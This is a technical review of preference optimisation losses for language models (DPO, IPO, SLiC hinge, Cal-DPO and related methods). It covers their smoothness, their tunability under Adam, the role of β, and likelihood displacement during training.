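# Smoothness and tunability of preference optimisation losses for language models

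## How preference losses work, and what smoothness means

Preference optimisation is a way of fine-tuning a language model on comparisons. Each training example, called a preference pair, consists of a prompt and two responses, one of which a human rater or another model has marked as better. Training adjusts the model's weights to favour the better response (the "chosen" one) over the worse (the "rejected" one) by minimising a loss, a number that is high when the model favours the rejected response. The best-known method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), dates from 2023, and many later variants change little except the formula for the loss. Some of these formulas give smooth curves, while others give curves with corners or flat stretches. One published claim is that a particular loss is hard to tune because it is not smooth, and judging that claim requires exact definitions.

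### From comparisons to a loss

The reference model is the model before preference training, usually after supervised fine-tuning on good responses. Its weights stay fixed, while the model being trained starts as a copy and diverges as its weights are updated. The theory treats both models as policies, where $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the trained model answers prompt $x$ with response $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model.

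Most derivations link comparisons to quality through the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives every response a hidden score, the reward $r(x,y)$, and makes the rater's choice depend only on the difference:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model, two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be preferred. A reward difference of 1 gives the higher-reward response a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. This limits which preferences the model can fit. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that preferences fit the model if and only if their log-odds sum to zero around every triangle of responses. Suppose raters prefer A to B 73% of the time, and B to C 73% of the time.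 The model then requires them to prefer A to C 88% of the time. If they do so only 80% of the time, their ordering is still consistent, but no set of rewards reproduces their choices, so a larger network does not help.

Given a reward, the usual aim is to raise it without straying far from the reference model:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

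The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the trained model's own responses. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, so β sets how strongly the objective penalises moving away from the reference model. The older pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback, first fits a separate reward model to the comparisons and then maximises this objective by reinforcement learning. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to avoid both stages. Their derivation has four steps.

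The first finds the best policy in closed form. Dividing the objective by −β and collecting terms turns it into the KL divergence between π and one particular distribution, plus a term that π cannot affect. That distribution is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

A KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are the same, so the optimum is π*, which reweights each response's probability under the reference model by the exponential of its reward. The partition function $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, but the formula is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response.

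The second step solves the same equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

In the third, the awkward term disappears. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it is the same for the chosen response $y_w$ and the rejected response $y_l$, and subtracting one reward from the other removes it. What remains is βΔ, where

$$\Delta=\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

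The fourth step puts βΔ into the Bradley-Terry formula. The model now assigns probability σ(βΔ) to the choice that the rater actually made, and maximum likelihood means minimising the negative logarithm of that probability, averaged over the data:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta).$$

Hu, He and Wipf (2024) point out in *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* that the closed form in the first step requires a policy flexible enough to take any shape. They prove that the equivalence no longer strictly holds under ordinary constraints such as early stopping or weight decay. Real training always has some constraint of this kind, so it is safer to treat the derivation as a motivation for the loss and to study the loss as a function in its own right.

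### One gap, several losses

The log-ratio gap, Δ, measures how much more the trained model favours the chosen response over the rejected one than the reference model does. Multiplying Δ by β gives the implicit reward gap, which is the model's estimate of how much better the chosen response is. At the start of training, both gaps are zero for every pair.

The gap Δ can be positive even when both responses have become less probable and the rejected one is still more likely than the chosen one. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −34, and training changes these to −41 and −39, then Δ = (−41 + 40) − (−39 + 34) = 4. This is a clear success as measured by the loss, yet the rejected response is still about seven times as likely as the chosen one. Wills and colleagues make both points in general form and conclude that a gap with the right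 sign does not by itself establish better output.

The DPO loss is one of several functions of this gap. Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed in *Generalized Preference Optimization* that predicting which of two responses was preferred amounts to binary classification, so any standard classification loss $f$ yields a preference method when βΔ replaces the classifier's output. Three cases matter most here.

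| Method | Loss on one pair | Counterpart in classical statistics |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\log(1+e^{-\beta\Delta})$, the same as $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | logistic loss |
| IPO | $(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | squared loss |
| SLiC, normalised by the reference model | $\max(0,\,1-\beta\Delta)$ | hinge loss |

IPO (identity preference optimisation) is derived without assuming Bradley-Terry. It maximises the probability of being preferred to a fixed opponent, under the same KL penalty. The hinge loss in the original SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) compared the trained model's probabilities for the two responses without dividing them by the reference model's. Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, credit a follow-up paper by Liu and colleagues with adding that normalisation. The table gives this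 later version. Agarwal, Dann and Marinov (2025), in *Design Considerations in Offline Preference-based RL*, place a longer list of methods in one scheme, where the methods differ in the loss, the model that normalises the probabilities, and any extra constraint.

Not every function can serve as a preference loss. Tang and colleagues require the loss to be decreasing at Δ = 0, because otherwise the first training step would push the pair the wrong way or not at all. Hu and colleagues require only that the loss be differentiable and rise steadily on either side of its minimum, which allows non-convex losses.

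### Five properties of a curve

Here $z$ is the gap and $f(z)$ is the loss on one pair. The following properties depend only on $f$, not on any neural network.

- A function is continuous if it has no jumps. The hinge $\max(0,1-z)$ is continuous; a loss that charges 1 for a wrongly ordered pair and 0 for a correctly ordered one jumps at $z=0$.
- It is differentiable if it has a definite slope $f'(z)$ at every point. The square $z^2$ is differentiable, while the hinge is not, because its slope jumps at the kink $z=1$.
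- It is smooth if the slope exists everywhere and also changes at a bounded rate, so that for some constant $L$ and all points $a$ and $b$, $|f'(a)-f'(b)|\le L\,|a-b|$. For $z^2$ the constant is 2.
- It is convex if a straight line between two points of the graph never passes below the graph. The hinge is convex, kink and all.
- Its curvature is the second derivative $f''(z)$. For $z^2$ it is 2 everywhere; on the straight parts of the hinge it is 0, and at the kink it does not exist.

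Here "smooth" always means the bounded version above, but usage varies. *Optimization with First Order Algorithms* (2024) calls any differentiable function smooth and reserves "L-smooth" for the bounded version. The exponential loss $e^{-z}$, also in Tang and colleagues' list, is smooth only in the broader sense. It has derivatives of every order, but its slope changes faster and faster as $z$ becomes more negative, so no constant $L$ bounds how fast the slope changes.

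The bound has a practical meaning. For a function of many variables, *Handbook of Convergence Theorems for (Stochastic) Gradient Methods* (2023) proves that an L-smooth $f$ satisfies

$$f(y)\le f(x)+\langle\nabla f(x),\,y-x\rangle+\tfrac{L}{2}\|y-x\|^2 .$$

The inequality means that the straight-line forecast from the gradient can underestimate the loss by at most a known quadratic amount. A gradient step with learning rate η no greater than 1/L therefore lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{\eta}{2}\|\nabla f\|^2$. The larger $L$ is, the smaller the step must be to guarantee this decrease. The inequality concerns plain gradient descent with exact gradients, so it is only a guide for language models, which train on noisy batches with other optimisers. If the loss has a lower bound, the gradients must eventually become small, but a small gradient need not mean that the minimum is near. *Mathematics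 of Data Science* (2026) gives the example $\varepsilon\log(1+e^{x})$, a logistic curve whose slope stays below ε everywhere, however far its value is above the lower bound.

The inequality does not require convexity. The Savage loss, $1/(1+e^{z})^2$, is smooth but not convex. It falls from near 1 for badly ordered pairs to near 0 for well ordered ones, and its second derivative is bounded but negative for $z$ below about −0.69. Tang and colleagues mistakenly include it in a table of convex losses. The hinge loss is convex but not smooth.

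### From the gap to the weights

An optimiser changes weights, of which a language model has billions, and the gap moves only as a consequence. Let θ stand for the weights, so that the loss on a pair is $f(\Delta(\theta))$. The chain rule gives the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}=f'(\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta,\qquad \nabla_\theta\Delta=\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi(y_l\mid x).$$

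The reference model drops out of the second expression because its weights do not change. The direction $\nabla_\theta\Delta$ raises the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and it has the same form in DPO, IPO and the normalised hinge. Only the slope, a single number per pair that multiplies this direction, depends on the choice of loss. The slope matters in practice, since the language model could degenerate when Rafailov and colleagues removed the weighting that it supplies in DPO.

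Differentiating again gives the matrix of second derivatives, the Hessian:

$$\nabla^2_\theta \mathcal{L}=f''(\Delta)\,\nabla_\theta\Delta\,\nabla_\theta\Delta^{\top}+f'(\Delta)\,\nabla^2_\theta\Delta .$$

The first term is the curvature of the loss times an outer product, so it is positive semidefinite when $f$ is convex. The second term is the slope of the loss times the Hessian of the gap. This Hessian depends on the network, not on the choice of loss, and can have eigenvalues of either sign.

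A toy network with one weight shows the effect. Let Δ = w² and take the logistic loss with β = 1, which is both smooth and convex in Δ. At w = 0 the first term vanishes, the slope of the loss in Δ is −1/2, and the second derivative of w² is 2, so the loss has curvature −1 in w and a local maximum there. Smoothness can also be lost. The squared loss (Δ − 1)² is smooth in Δ, but it becomes (w² − 1)², whose curvature grows without limit as w grows. A loss that is smooth and convex in the gap may therefore be neither in the weights, so any theorem that assumes these properties of the whole training problem needs a separate argument about the network.

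### Why overall scale matters little under Adam

If somebody multiplies a loss by 100, every slope and every gradient grows a hundredfold. With plain gradient descent that is the same as multiplying the learning rate by 100, and training may well diverge. Most language-model training uses Adam or a relative of it, where the effect is much smaller. Adam keeps a running average $m$ of each weight's gradient and a running average $v$ of its square, and moves the weight by

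$$-\alpha\,\frac{\hat m}{\sqrt{\hat v}+\epsilon},$$

where α is the learning rate, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and the hats mark a correction for the first steps. A constant factor on the loss multiplies $\hat m$ and $\sqrt{\hat v}$ alike, and cancels. Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, list this invariance among the method's advantages. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states the conditions exactly: the factor must stay the same over all steps, and ε must be zero. RMSprop, the optimiser in the original DPO experiments, also tracks the size of recent gradients.

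This resolves some apparent disagreements between papers. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) writes IPO as (βΔ − ½)², which is β² times the form in the table above. At β = 0.1 the two losses differ by a factor of 100, but they should train almost identically under Adam. Tang and colleagues instead write (βΔ − 1)², which moves the target for Δ from 1/(2β) to 1/β. This change has the same effect as halving β, and no optimiser cancels it.

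Adam cannot undo differences in gradient size between examples in a batch, because the gradients are averaged before Adam rescales them. *Scale-Invariant Training for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) demonstrates this with three data sources of different magnitude. With a loss whose gradient depended on magnitude, the largest source reached the error threshold in about 10 steps and the smallest in about 105, even with Adam. With a loss whose gradient did not, all three reached it in about 10. Those were forecasting models, but the arithmetic is the same for preference pairs. If a loss pushes one pair ten times as hard as another, that ratio remains after Adam rescales the gradient. A loss's relative slopes at different gaps therefore affect the weights, while its overall height mostly does not.

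One limit on this cancellation is ε, typically 10⁻⁸. Once gradients shrink to that size, ε dominates the denominator and scale matters again. The training runs in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) had this problem, and a smaller ε fixed it.

Gradient clipping, which caps the length of the gradient before Adam uses it, is a more common cause. With a cap of 1, gradients of length 0.5 and 4 from two successive batches are clipped to 0.5 and 1. If the loss is multiplied by ten, both gradients exceed the cap and are clipped to 1, so the second batch loses its greater weight. *Differentially Private Generation of Small Images* (2020) describes the same two regimes when each example's gradient is clipped separately. The cap cancels out under Adam when it is below the smallest gradient length, but above that the individual lengths matter.

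Adding terms to the loss also breaks the invariance. *3D-Properties* (2024) describes the original SLiC loss as a hinge plus a separately weighted term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response. Multiplying only the hinge by ten is equivalent to cutting that weight to a tenth, which shifts the balance between the two terms.

### What tunability means

A method's hyperparameters are the settings chosen before training, such as β and the learning rate. In this report, tunability means how wide a range of these settings gives near-best results, and how many training runs it takes to find that range. Some papers use the word in nearly the opposite sense. Probst, Boulesteix and Bischl (2018), in *Tunability*, developed measures of it to help users decide whether tuning is worth the time, and *To tune or not to tune?* (2021) computes it from the difference between the best configuration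 and a reference configuration on each dataset. An algorithm that scores high on these measures can improve a lot with tuning, and is to that extent more demanding.

Three measurements are useful for preference losses. The spread of final scores over a sweep, meaning a set of runs at different settings, shows how much a bad choice of setting can lower the score. The width of the good region shows how easy it is to avoid a bad choice. One can express this width as the ratio of the largest to the smallest β that scores within, say, one point of the best. A ratio is better than a difference because people usually search β in multiples. Rafailov and colleagues, for example, tried 0.05, 0.1, 1 and 5 in their sentiment experiment. The variance over random seeds, from repeated runs at one setting, gives the noise level for the other two measurements. If runs that differ only in their seed vary by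 two points of win rate, a one-point advantage for some value of β is weak evidence that the value is better.

Any such comparison also depends on the grid of β values. The same β sets a different target or steepness in each loss, so a shared grid can fall in the middle of one method's good range and at the edge of another's. The second method will then look hard to tune because of the choice of grid.

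## Slope and curvature of the logistic, squared and hinge losses

The slope and curvature of each loss are its first and second derivatives. For DPO, the derivative of $\log(1+e^{-t})$ is $-\sigma(-t)$, and the chain rule multiplies the slope by $\beta$ and the curvature by $\beta^2$.

| Loss on one pair | Slope in Δ | Curvature in Δ |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: $-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)$ | $-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$ | $\beta^2\,\sigma(\beta\Delta)\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$, at most $\beta^2/4$ |
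| IPO: $(\Delta-\frac{1}{2\beta})^2$ | $2\Delta-\frac{1}{\beta}$ | 2 |
| Hinge: $\max(0,1-\beta\Delta)$ | $-\beta$ below $\Delta=1/\beta$, zero above | zero, undefined at $\Delta=1/\beta$ |

Training widens the gap where the slope is negative and narrows it where the slope is positive. The next table uses β = 0.1. At a gap of 10, the odds of the chosen response against the rejected one are about 22,000 times what they were under the reference model. For two responses of 100 tokens each, this takes a shift of only 0.05 in the average log-probability per token, up for the chosen response and down for the rejected one.

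| β = 0.1 | Δ = 0 | Δ = 10 | Δ = 50 | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO slope | −0.05 | −0.027 | −0.0007 | 0.0025 at Δ = 0, then falling |
| IPO slope | −10 | +10 | +90 | 2 everywhere |
| Hinge slope | −0.1 | undefined | 0 | 0 except at the kink |

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024), which introduced IPO, multiplies the loss by an extra factor of β. With that factor, the slopes at these three gaps would be −1, +1 and +9. The ratios between the slopes are the same, and under Adam the ratios matter most.

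### The slope as a weight on each pair

The slope is the only part of a pair's update that depends on the choice of loss. In *Towards Disentangled Preference Optimization Dynamics*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow separate weights for raising the chosen response and lowering the rejected one. For DPO and IPO, both weights equal the slope with its sign reversed.

Each row of the second table therefore shows how a loss weights pairs. Under the logistic loss, a new pair at Δ = 0 gets about 75 times the weight of a pair at Δ = 50, so the influence of a well-ordered pair shrinks but never reaches zero. The hinge loss gives full weight to pairs below Δ = 10 and none to pairs above it. Under the squared loss, a pair at Δ = 50 gets nine times the weight of a new one and pushes in the opposite direction, because it has overshot the target of 5. It would cancel nine new pairs in the same batch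 if all ten moved the model's weights along the same line.

The losses also differ on badly ordered pairs. At Δ = −20 the logistic slope is −0.088, less than twice its starting value, and its magnitude never exceeds β. The hinge slope is still −0.1. The squared loss has a slope of −50, five times its starting value, and the magnitude keeps growing as Δ becomes more negative. If the label on such a pair is wrong, the squared loss gives the mistake far more influence than the other two.

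### The double role of β

For the logistic and hinge losses, β appears in the slope twice. The factor in front scales the slope for every pair. The factor inside sets the gap, Δ, beyond which a pair has little or no effect. The hinge slope becomes zero at Δ = 1/β, and the logistic slope falls to a tenth of its initial value at about Δ = 2.9/β. In the form of IPO used here, β enters only through the target, 1/(2β), which also determines the initial slope, −1/β.

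Changing the learning rate can reproduce only the effect of the outer factor of β. Lowering β from 0.1 to 0.01 in DPO and multiplying the learning rate by ten leaves the first step of plain gradient descent unchanged, because the larger learning rate offsets the drop in slope at Δ = 0 from −0.05 to −0.005. Later steps differ because β also changes how pairs are weighted. At β = 0.1 a pair at Δ = 50 has about 1% of a new pair's weight, while at β = 0.01 it still has 76%, so training keeps widening gaps that the original run would barely change. Under Adam the outer factor largely cancels, so β mainly affects the relative weights of the pairs.

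Curvature helps to compare β across losses. Tang and colleagues expand a general loss around the starting point:

$$f(\beta\Delta)\approx f(0)+f'(0)\,\beta\Delta+\tfrac12 f''(0)\,\beta^2\Delta^2 .$$

The linear term widens the gap, and the quadratic term, when $f''(0)$ is positive, holds the model near the reference. The ratio of curvature to slope, in magnitude, measures how strongly the loss regularises. In the table, IPO's slope at Δ = 0 is 200 times DPO's, and its curvature is 800 times DPO's. A constant factor on the loss accounts for 200 in both, which leaves a factor of four as the difference in shape. Equivalently, the parabola that best fits the DPO curve at Δ = 0 has its minimum at Δ = 20, whereas IPO's minimum is at Δ = 5. To match DPO's ratio at β = 0.1 near the start of training, IPO needs β = 0.025.

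This agrees with Tang and colleagues, who conclude that the logistic loss needs a higher β than the squared loss for the same regularisation, and whose sweeps also support this. The expansion is not useful for the hinge loss, because the hinge has zero curvature at Δ = 0 and its approximation is therefore a straight line with no restoring term. Only the kink stops the gap from growing, and the expansion cannot represent it.

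### Pairs that are always ranked one way

The DPO curve slopes downward everywhere. On a pair that every rater ranks the same way, a larger gap therefore always gives a lower loss, and the minimum of zero lies at infinity. Disagreement among raters changes this. If a share $p$ of them prefers one response, then a share $1-p$ of the labels pushes the other way, and the expected logistic loss is lowest where σ(βΔ) = p, that is, at

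$$\Delta=\frac1\beta\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The same calculation gives a best gap of $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ for the squared loss. For the hinge loss, the best gap is at the kink, however large the majority is.

| Share preferring the response, β = 0.1 | Best gap, logistic | Best gap, squared | Best gap, hinge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13.9 | 3.0 | 10 |
| 99% | 46 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 100% | no finite value | 5 | any gap from 10 up |

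Only the logistic loss recovers the log-odds, which is the right target if the Bradley-Terry model is true and the shares are accurate. The shares are seldom accurate in preference data, because most pairs have a single label and the observed share is therefore 100% even when raters would disagree. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues give the example of a true share of 80%. With three independent labels on such a pair, all three favour the better response about half the time (0.8³ = 0.51), and DPO's optimum then gives the rejected response a probability of zero. No value of β prevents this, because β only divides the log-odds, which are already infinite.

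They attribute the problem to the quantity DPO maximises. Their general objective, ΨPO, maximises the average of some increasing function Ψ of the preference probability, minus the KL penalty. When the Bradley-Terry model holds, DPO and the older reinforcement-learning pipeline correspond to taking the log-odds for Ψ. Moving a preference from 50% to 60% adds 0.4 to the log-odds, while moving it from 99% to 99.9% adds 2.3. Because log-odds have no upper limit, the KL penalty cannot counterbalance them. IPO takes Ψ to be the identity, so the preference term stays between 0 and 1. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) gives the same explanation for why IPO resists over-optimisation.

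The finite target comes out of the derivation in two steps. IPO's sampled loss treats the gap between two responses as a regression problem, with the target 1/β when the first response wins and 0 when it loses. Every labelled pair supplies one example of each kind, since it can be read in either order. Averaging the two squared errors gives

$$\tfrac12\Big[\big(\Delta-\tfrac1\beta\big)^2+\Delta^2\Big]=\Big(\Delta-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\text{constant},$$

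so the target is halfway between the two. Take a case with only two possible responses, a uniform reference model and raters who always prefer the first. IPO's optimum gives the first response a probability of σ(1/(2β)), which is 99% at β = 0.1, 62% at β = 1 and 51% at β = 10. DPO's optimum gives it 100% at all three.

To check the behaviour on sampled data, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained a three-response policy on three comparisons: a beats b, b beats c, and a beats c. They ran Adam for 18,000 steps, with ten random seeds per setting. DPO ended with all the probability on a for every β they tried, while IPO stayed near the uniform reference when β was large. Under plain gradient descent, the fading logistic slope shrinks the updates, so the gap on such a pair grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Adam's rescaling cancels much of this shrinkage when the slopes of all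 pairs shrink together, so the gap keeps growing at a fairly steady pace.

It is less clear how much this matters for a language model. Tang and colleagues reproduced the effect and grouped the logistic loss with those that let the policy drift towards determinism, and the squared and hinge losses with those that resist this drift. They add that preferences over real responses are almost never deterministic, and that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice. The IPO paper notes that early stopping also helps. The older pipeline, unlike DPO, trained a separate reward model. That model never fitted the infinite rewards that unanimous labels imply, and this underfitting kept the final policy close to the reference.

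A fixed target can also leave the rejected response more likely than the chosen one. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that IPO's optimum is the reference model's log-ratio plus a constant margin, which is 5 at β = 0.1. If the reference model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −34, its log-ratio is −6. A model that drives the IPO loss on this pair to zero has a log-ratio of −1, so the rejected response is still 2.7 times as likely as the chosen one. Further training does not help, because the slope at the target is zero. A smaller β would correct this pair, but it would also loosen the constraint on every other pair.

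### Why both likelihoods can fall

An equal drop in both log-probabilities leaves Δ unchanged, so the value and slope of all three losses also stay the same. IPO's target does not prevent such a drop. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) observes that IPO controls the ratio of the two likelihoods but not the likelihoods themselves. An appendix to the IPO paper gives an example with three possible responses, where the data compare only the first two. With β = 1, a uniform reference and unanimous raters, the loss fixes the ratio between those two at about 1.65. Probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20% satisfy this, but so do 5%, 3% and 92%, so a policy can have the lowest possible loss and still nearly always produce a response that nobody rated.

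Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, use the term likelihood displacement for a fall in the average log-probability of the chosen responses as the loss decreases during training. They call the displacement benign if the lost probability goes to responses of similar meaning, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

Their simplest experiment rules out most other explanations. They took prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, gave the model one round of supervised fine-tuning, and then ran DPO on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01 at its lowest, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" over "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from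 0.99 to 0.03, but the gains went largely to variants such as lowercase "yes". They also report similar findings with IPO in place of DPO. In a more realistic test, they used preference training to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, but its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%.

Chen and colleagues give the arithmetic behind such a fall. Let $s_w$ and $s_l$ be the gradients of the two log-probabilities with respect to the weights, and let $d$ be the common weight that a loss such as DPO puts on both. For a small step on one pair, the log-probabilities change at the rates

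$$\dot z_w=d\,\big(\|s_w\|^2-\langle s_w,s_l\rangle\big),\qquad \dot z_l=d\,\big(\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_l\|^2\big).$$

The two responses answer the same prompt and share much of their wording, so their gradients usually point in similar directions and have a positive inner product. Suppose $s_w$ has length 1, $s_l$ has length 1.5 and the cosine between them is 0.8. With $d=1$, the log-probability of the chosen response changes at a rate of −0.2 and that of the rejected response at −1.05. The gap widens at a rate of 0.85, while both responses become less likely.

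Since $d$ multiplies both expressions, its size doesn't affect their signs, so on a given pair at a given moment, DPO, the normalised hinge below its kink and IPO below its target all move the chosen response in the same direction. The shape of the loss affects how long the drift lasts, because the hinge stops contributing at the kink while the logistic loss continues at a decreasing rate. Changing the direction requires weighting the two responses unequally. In the numerical example, the chosen response rises and the rejected one falls only if the chosen response's weight is between 1.2 and 1.875 times the other's. Chen and colleagues call such a range the disentanglement band, and their method, reward calibration, adjusts the two weights during training to bring their ratio into the band.

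Razin and colleagues score the similarity of a pair with nearly the same expression as $\langle s_w,s_l\rangle-\|s_w\|^2$, an inner product minus a squared length, but they compute it from the hidden vectors that the network produces for the two responses. A high score means that the model represents the two responses as near-duplicates. Removing high-scoring pairs from the data prevented the drop in refusals, and worked better than adding a loss term that rewards the likelihood of the chosen response.

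The explanation in *3D-Properties* is that as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, the derivative of the DPO loss with respect to that probability goes to infinity when β is below 1. This is consistent with the fading slope in Δ shown in the table, because the derivative is that slope divided by the probability. But a network computes probabilities from logits through a softmax, whose derivative contains the same probability as a factor and cancels the division. The pair's gradient with respect to the weights therefore fades, as the table indicates. The paper's toy experiment is still informative. In a small network with four prompts and ten responses, the chosen responses gained probability early in DPO training and lost it later, while responses absent from the data gained probability.

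### Anchoring each response separately

Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Cal-DPO*, respond by giving each response a target of its own. Write $a$ for the chosen response's log-ratio to the reference model and $b$ for the rejected one's, so that Δ = a − b. Their loss is

$$-\log\sigma(a-b)+\Big(a-\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2+\Big(b+\tfrac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2 .$$

The ideal targets would be the true rewards divided by β. Comparisons do not supply these rewards, so Cal-DPO assigns +½ to every chosen response and −½ to every rejected one. If both likelihoods fall, the loss now rises because $a$ moves away from its target.

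Despite its name, Cal-DPO at β = 0.1 is essentially a pair of squared losses, with the curvature of IPO rather than DPO and twice IPO's target for the gap $a-b$. At the start of training, the logistic term contributes −0.5 to the slope in $a$ and the squared term contributes −10. The logistic term shifts the minimum by less than 0.0001 from $a=5$ and $b=-5$, where the gap is 10.

In the experiments, the implicit reward of the chosen responses stayed positive under Cal-DPO and fell below zero under DPO. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 28.1% before preference training, 21.8% after DPO, 27.1% after IPO, 33.7% after SLiC and 34.9% after Cal-DPO. Cal-DPO beat DPO by 13.1 points but SLiC by only 1.2, and the results table does not report variation over seeds, so the results are much better evidence that separate targets help than that they beat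 every alternative.

Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, object to remedies that add a supervised or regression term, on the ground that the addition can compromise what the preference loss was meant to achieve. They look for the missing constraint inside DPO itself. For one labelled pair, their decomposition amounts to the identity

$$-\log\sigma(\beta\Delta)=-\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}+\log\Big(2\cosh\frac{\beta\Delta}{2}\Big).$$

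The first term is linear and pushes the gap up with constant force. The second is symmetric and convex, with its minimum at Δ = 0, and acts as the regulariser. As Δ grows, the regulariser's slope cancels more of the linear term's slope, so the slope of the logistic loss approaches zero. At β = 0.1, the linear term has a slope of −0.05 throughout. At Δ = 50, the regulariser has a slope of +0.0493, which leaves the −0.0007 in the table.

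The bowl-shaped term is the same whichever response won, so it needs no label and could apply to any two responses. Ordinary DPO computes it only on labelled pairs, where it depends only on the gap between the two responses. Guo and colleagues prove that if the term covers all possible responses and an optimum exists, the probabilities of all unlabelled responses change by the same factor relative to the reference model. Labelled responses end above that factor if they did better than average in the data, and below it if they did worse. An unseen response can then no longer gain probability relative to a preferred one, as "Yes" did relative to "No".

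Summing over all possible responses is infeasible, so PRO treats everything outside the labelled data as a single "hyper response", whose probability is one minus the total probability of the labelled responses. This requires no extra sampling. For long texts with log-probabilities of −40 and −34, the hyper response has a probability within 10⁻¹⁴ of 1 under both models, so its log-ratio is practically zero. Comparing a labelled response with it therefore ties that response's own log-ratio to zero. PRO thus anchors each response individually, as Cal-DPO does, but uses a bowl-shaped logistic loss whose gradient levels off away from the minimum, while the gradient of Cal-DPO's squared loss keeps growing.

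Guo and colleagues report results comparable to or better than DPO's. However, their theorem describes the optimum for a policy that can assign any probabilities to responses. The displacement that Razin and colleagues measured arises during training, before that optimum is reached, in a network that uses the same weights for all responses.

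## Training with hinge losses and other irregular shapes

The hinge loss has a kink and a flat region, so it is a natural test of whether a non-smooth loss makes preference training difficult. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi et al., 2023) applied it to human feedback on summaries of Reddit posts.

### How SLiC-HF works

SLiC-HF starts from a model fine-tuned on good summaries. In the main variant, this model writes eight candidate summaries of each post. A separate ranking model, trained on human comparisons, runs a knockout tournament among them, and each of the seven matches yields one preference pair. A simpler variant, SLiC-HF-direct, trains on the human comparisons themselves. Both minimise

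$$\max\big(0,\;\delta-\log\pi(y_w\mid x)+\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big)-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\text{target}}\mid x).$$

The first term is a hinge on the difference between the two log-probabilities. It pushes them apart until the chosen response's log-probability is higher by the margin δ, which Zhao and colleagues set to 1. The second term, weighted by λ, rewards the likelihood of a target text, either the human-written summary or the best-ranked candidate. It keeps the model near its starting point without a second copy of the weights in memory.

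Suppose the starting model gives the chosen response a log-probability of −40 and the rejected one −34. The difference is −6, so the hinge acts until the difference has risen by 7, to the margin of 1. If the two values were swapped, the difference would already be 6 and the hinge would not act. The starting model's log-probabilities thus determine which pairs the hinge acts on and for how long. Once a pair clears the margin, only the likelihood term remains. Chen and colleagues, who treat the chosen response as the target text, give the weights on the chosen and rejected responses as 1 + λ and 1 before the pair clears the margin, and λ and 0 afterwards.

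With a T5 model of 770 million parameters, the ranking model preferred the output to human-written summaries 45% of the time before this training, 83% after the direct variant and 86% after the main one. The main variant converged reliably. In the direct variant the loss fell as expected, but the summaries kept getting longer. Zhao and colleagues suspect that this happened because the human comparisons contain summaries by other models. Both variants use the same hinge, so its kink is unlikely to be the cause.

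The SLiC-HF paper also describes its method as easier to tune than PPO (proximal policy optimisation), the usual reinforcement-learning algorithm in the older pipeline. The researchers compared their summaries with the published outputs of an existing PPO model and did not tune PPO themselves, so the comparison does not measure tuning effort.

### Dividing by the reference model

*Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) divided the probabilities by the reference model's. This gives the normalised hinge, $\max(0,1-\beta\Delta)$, which has a margin in Δ of 1/β. The paper writes γ for this β because it uses a different β to control sampling. It dropped the likelihood term after finding it brought no significant improvement.

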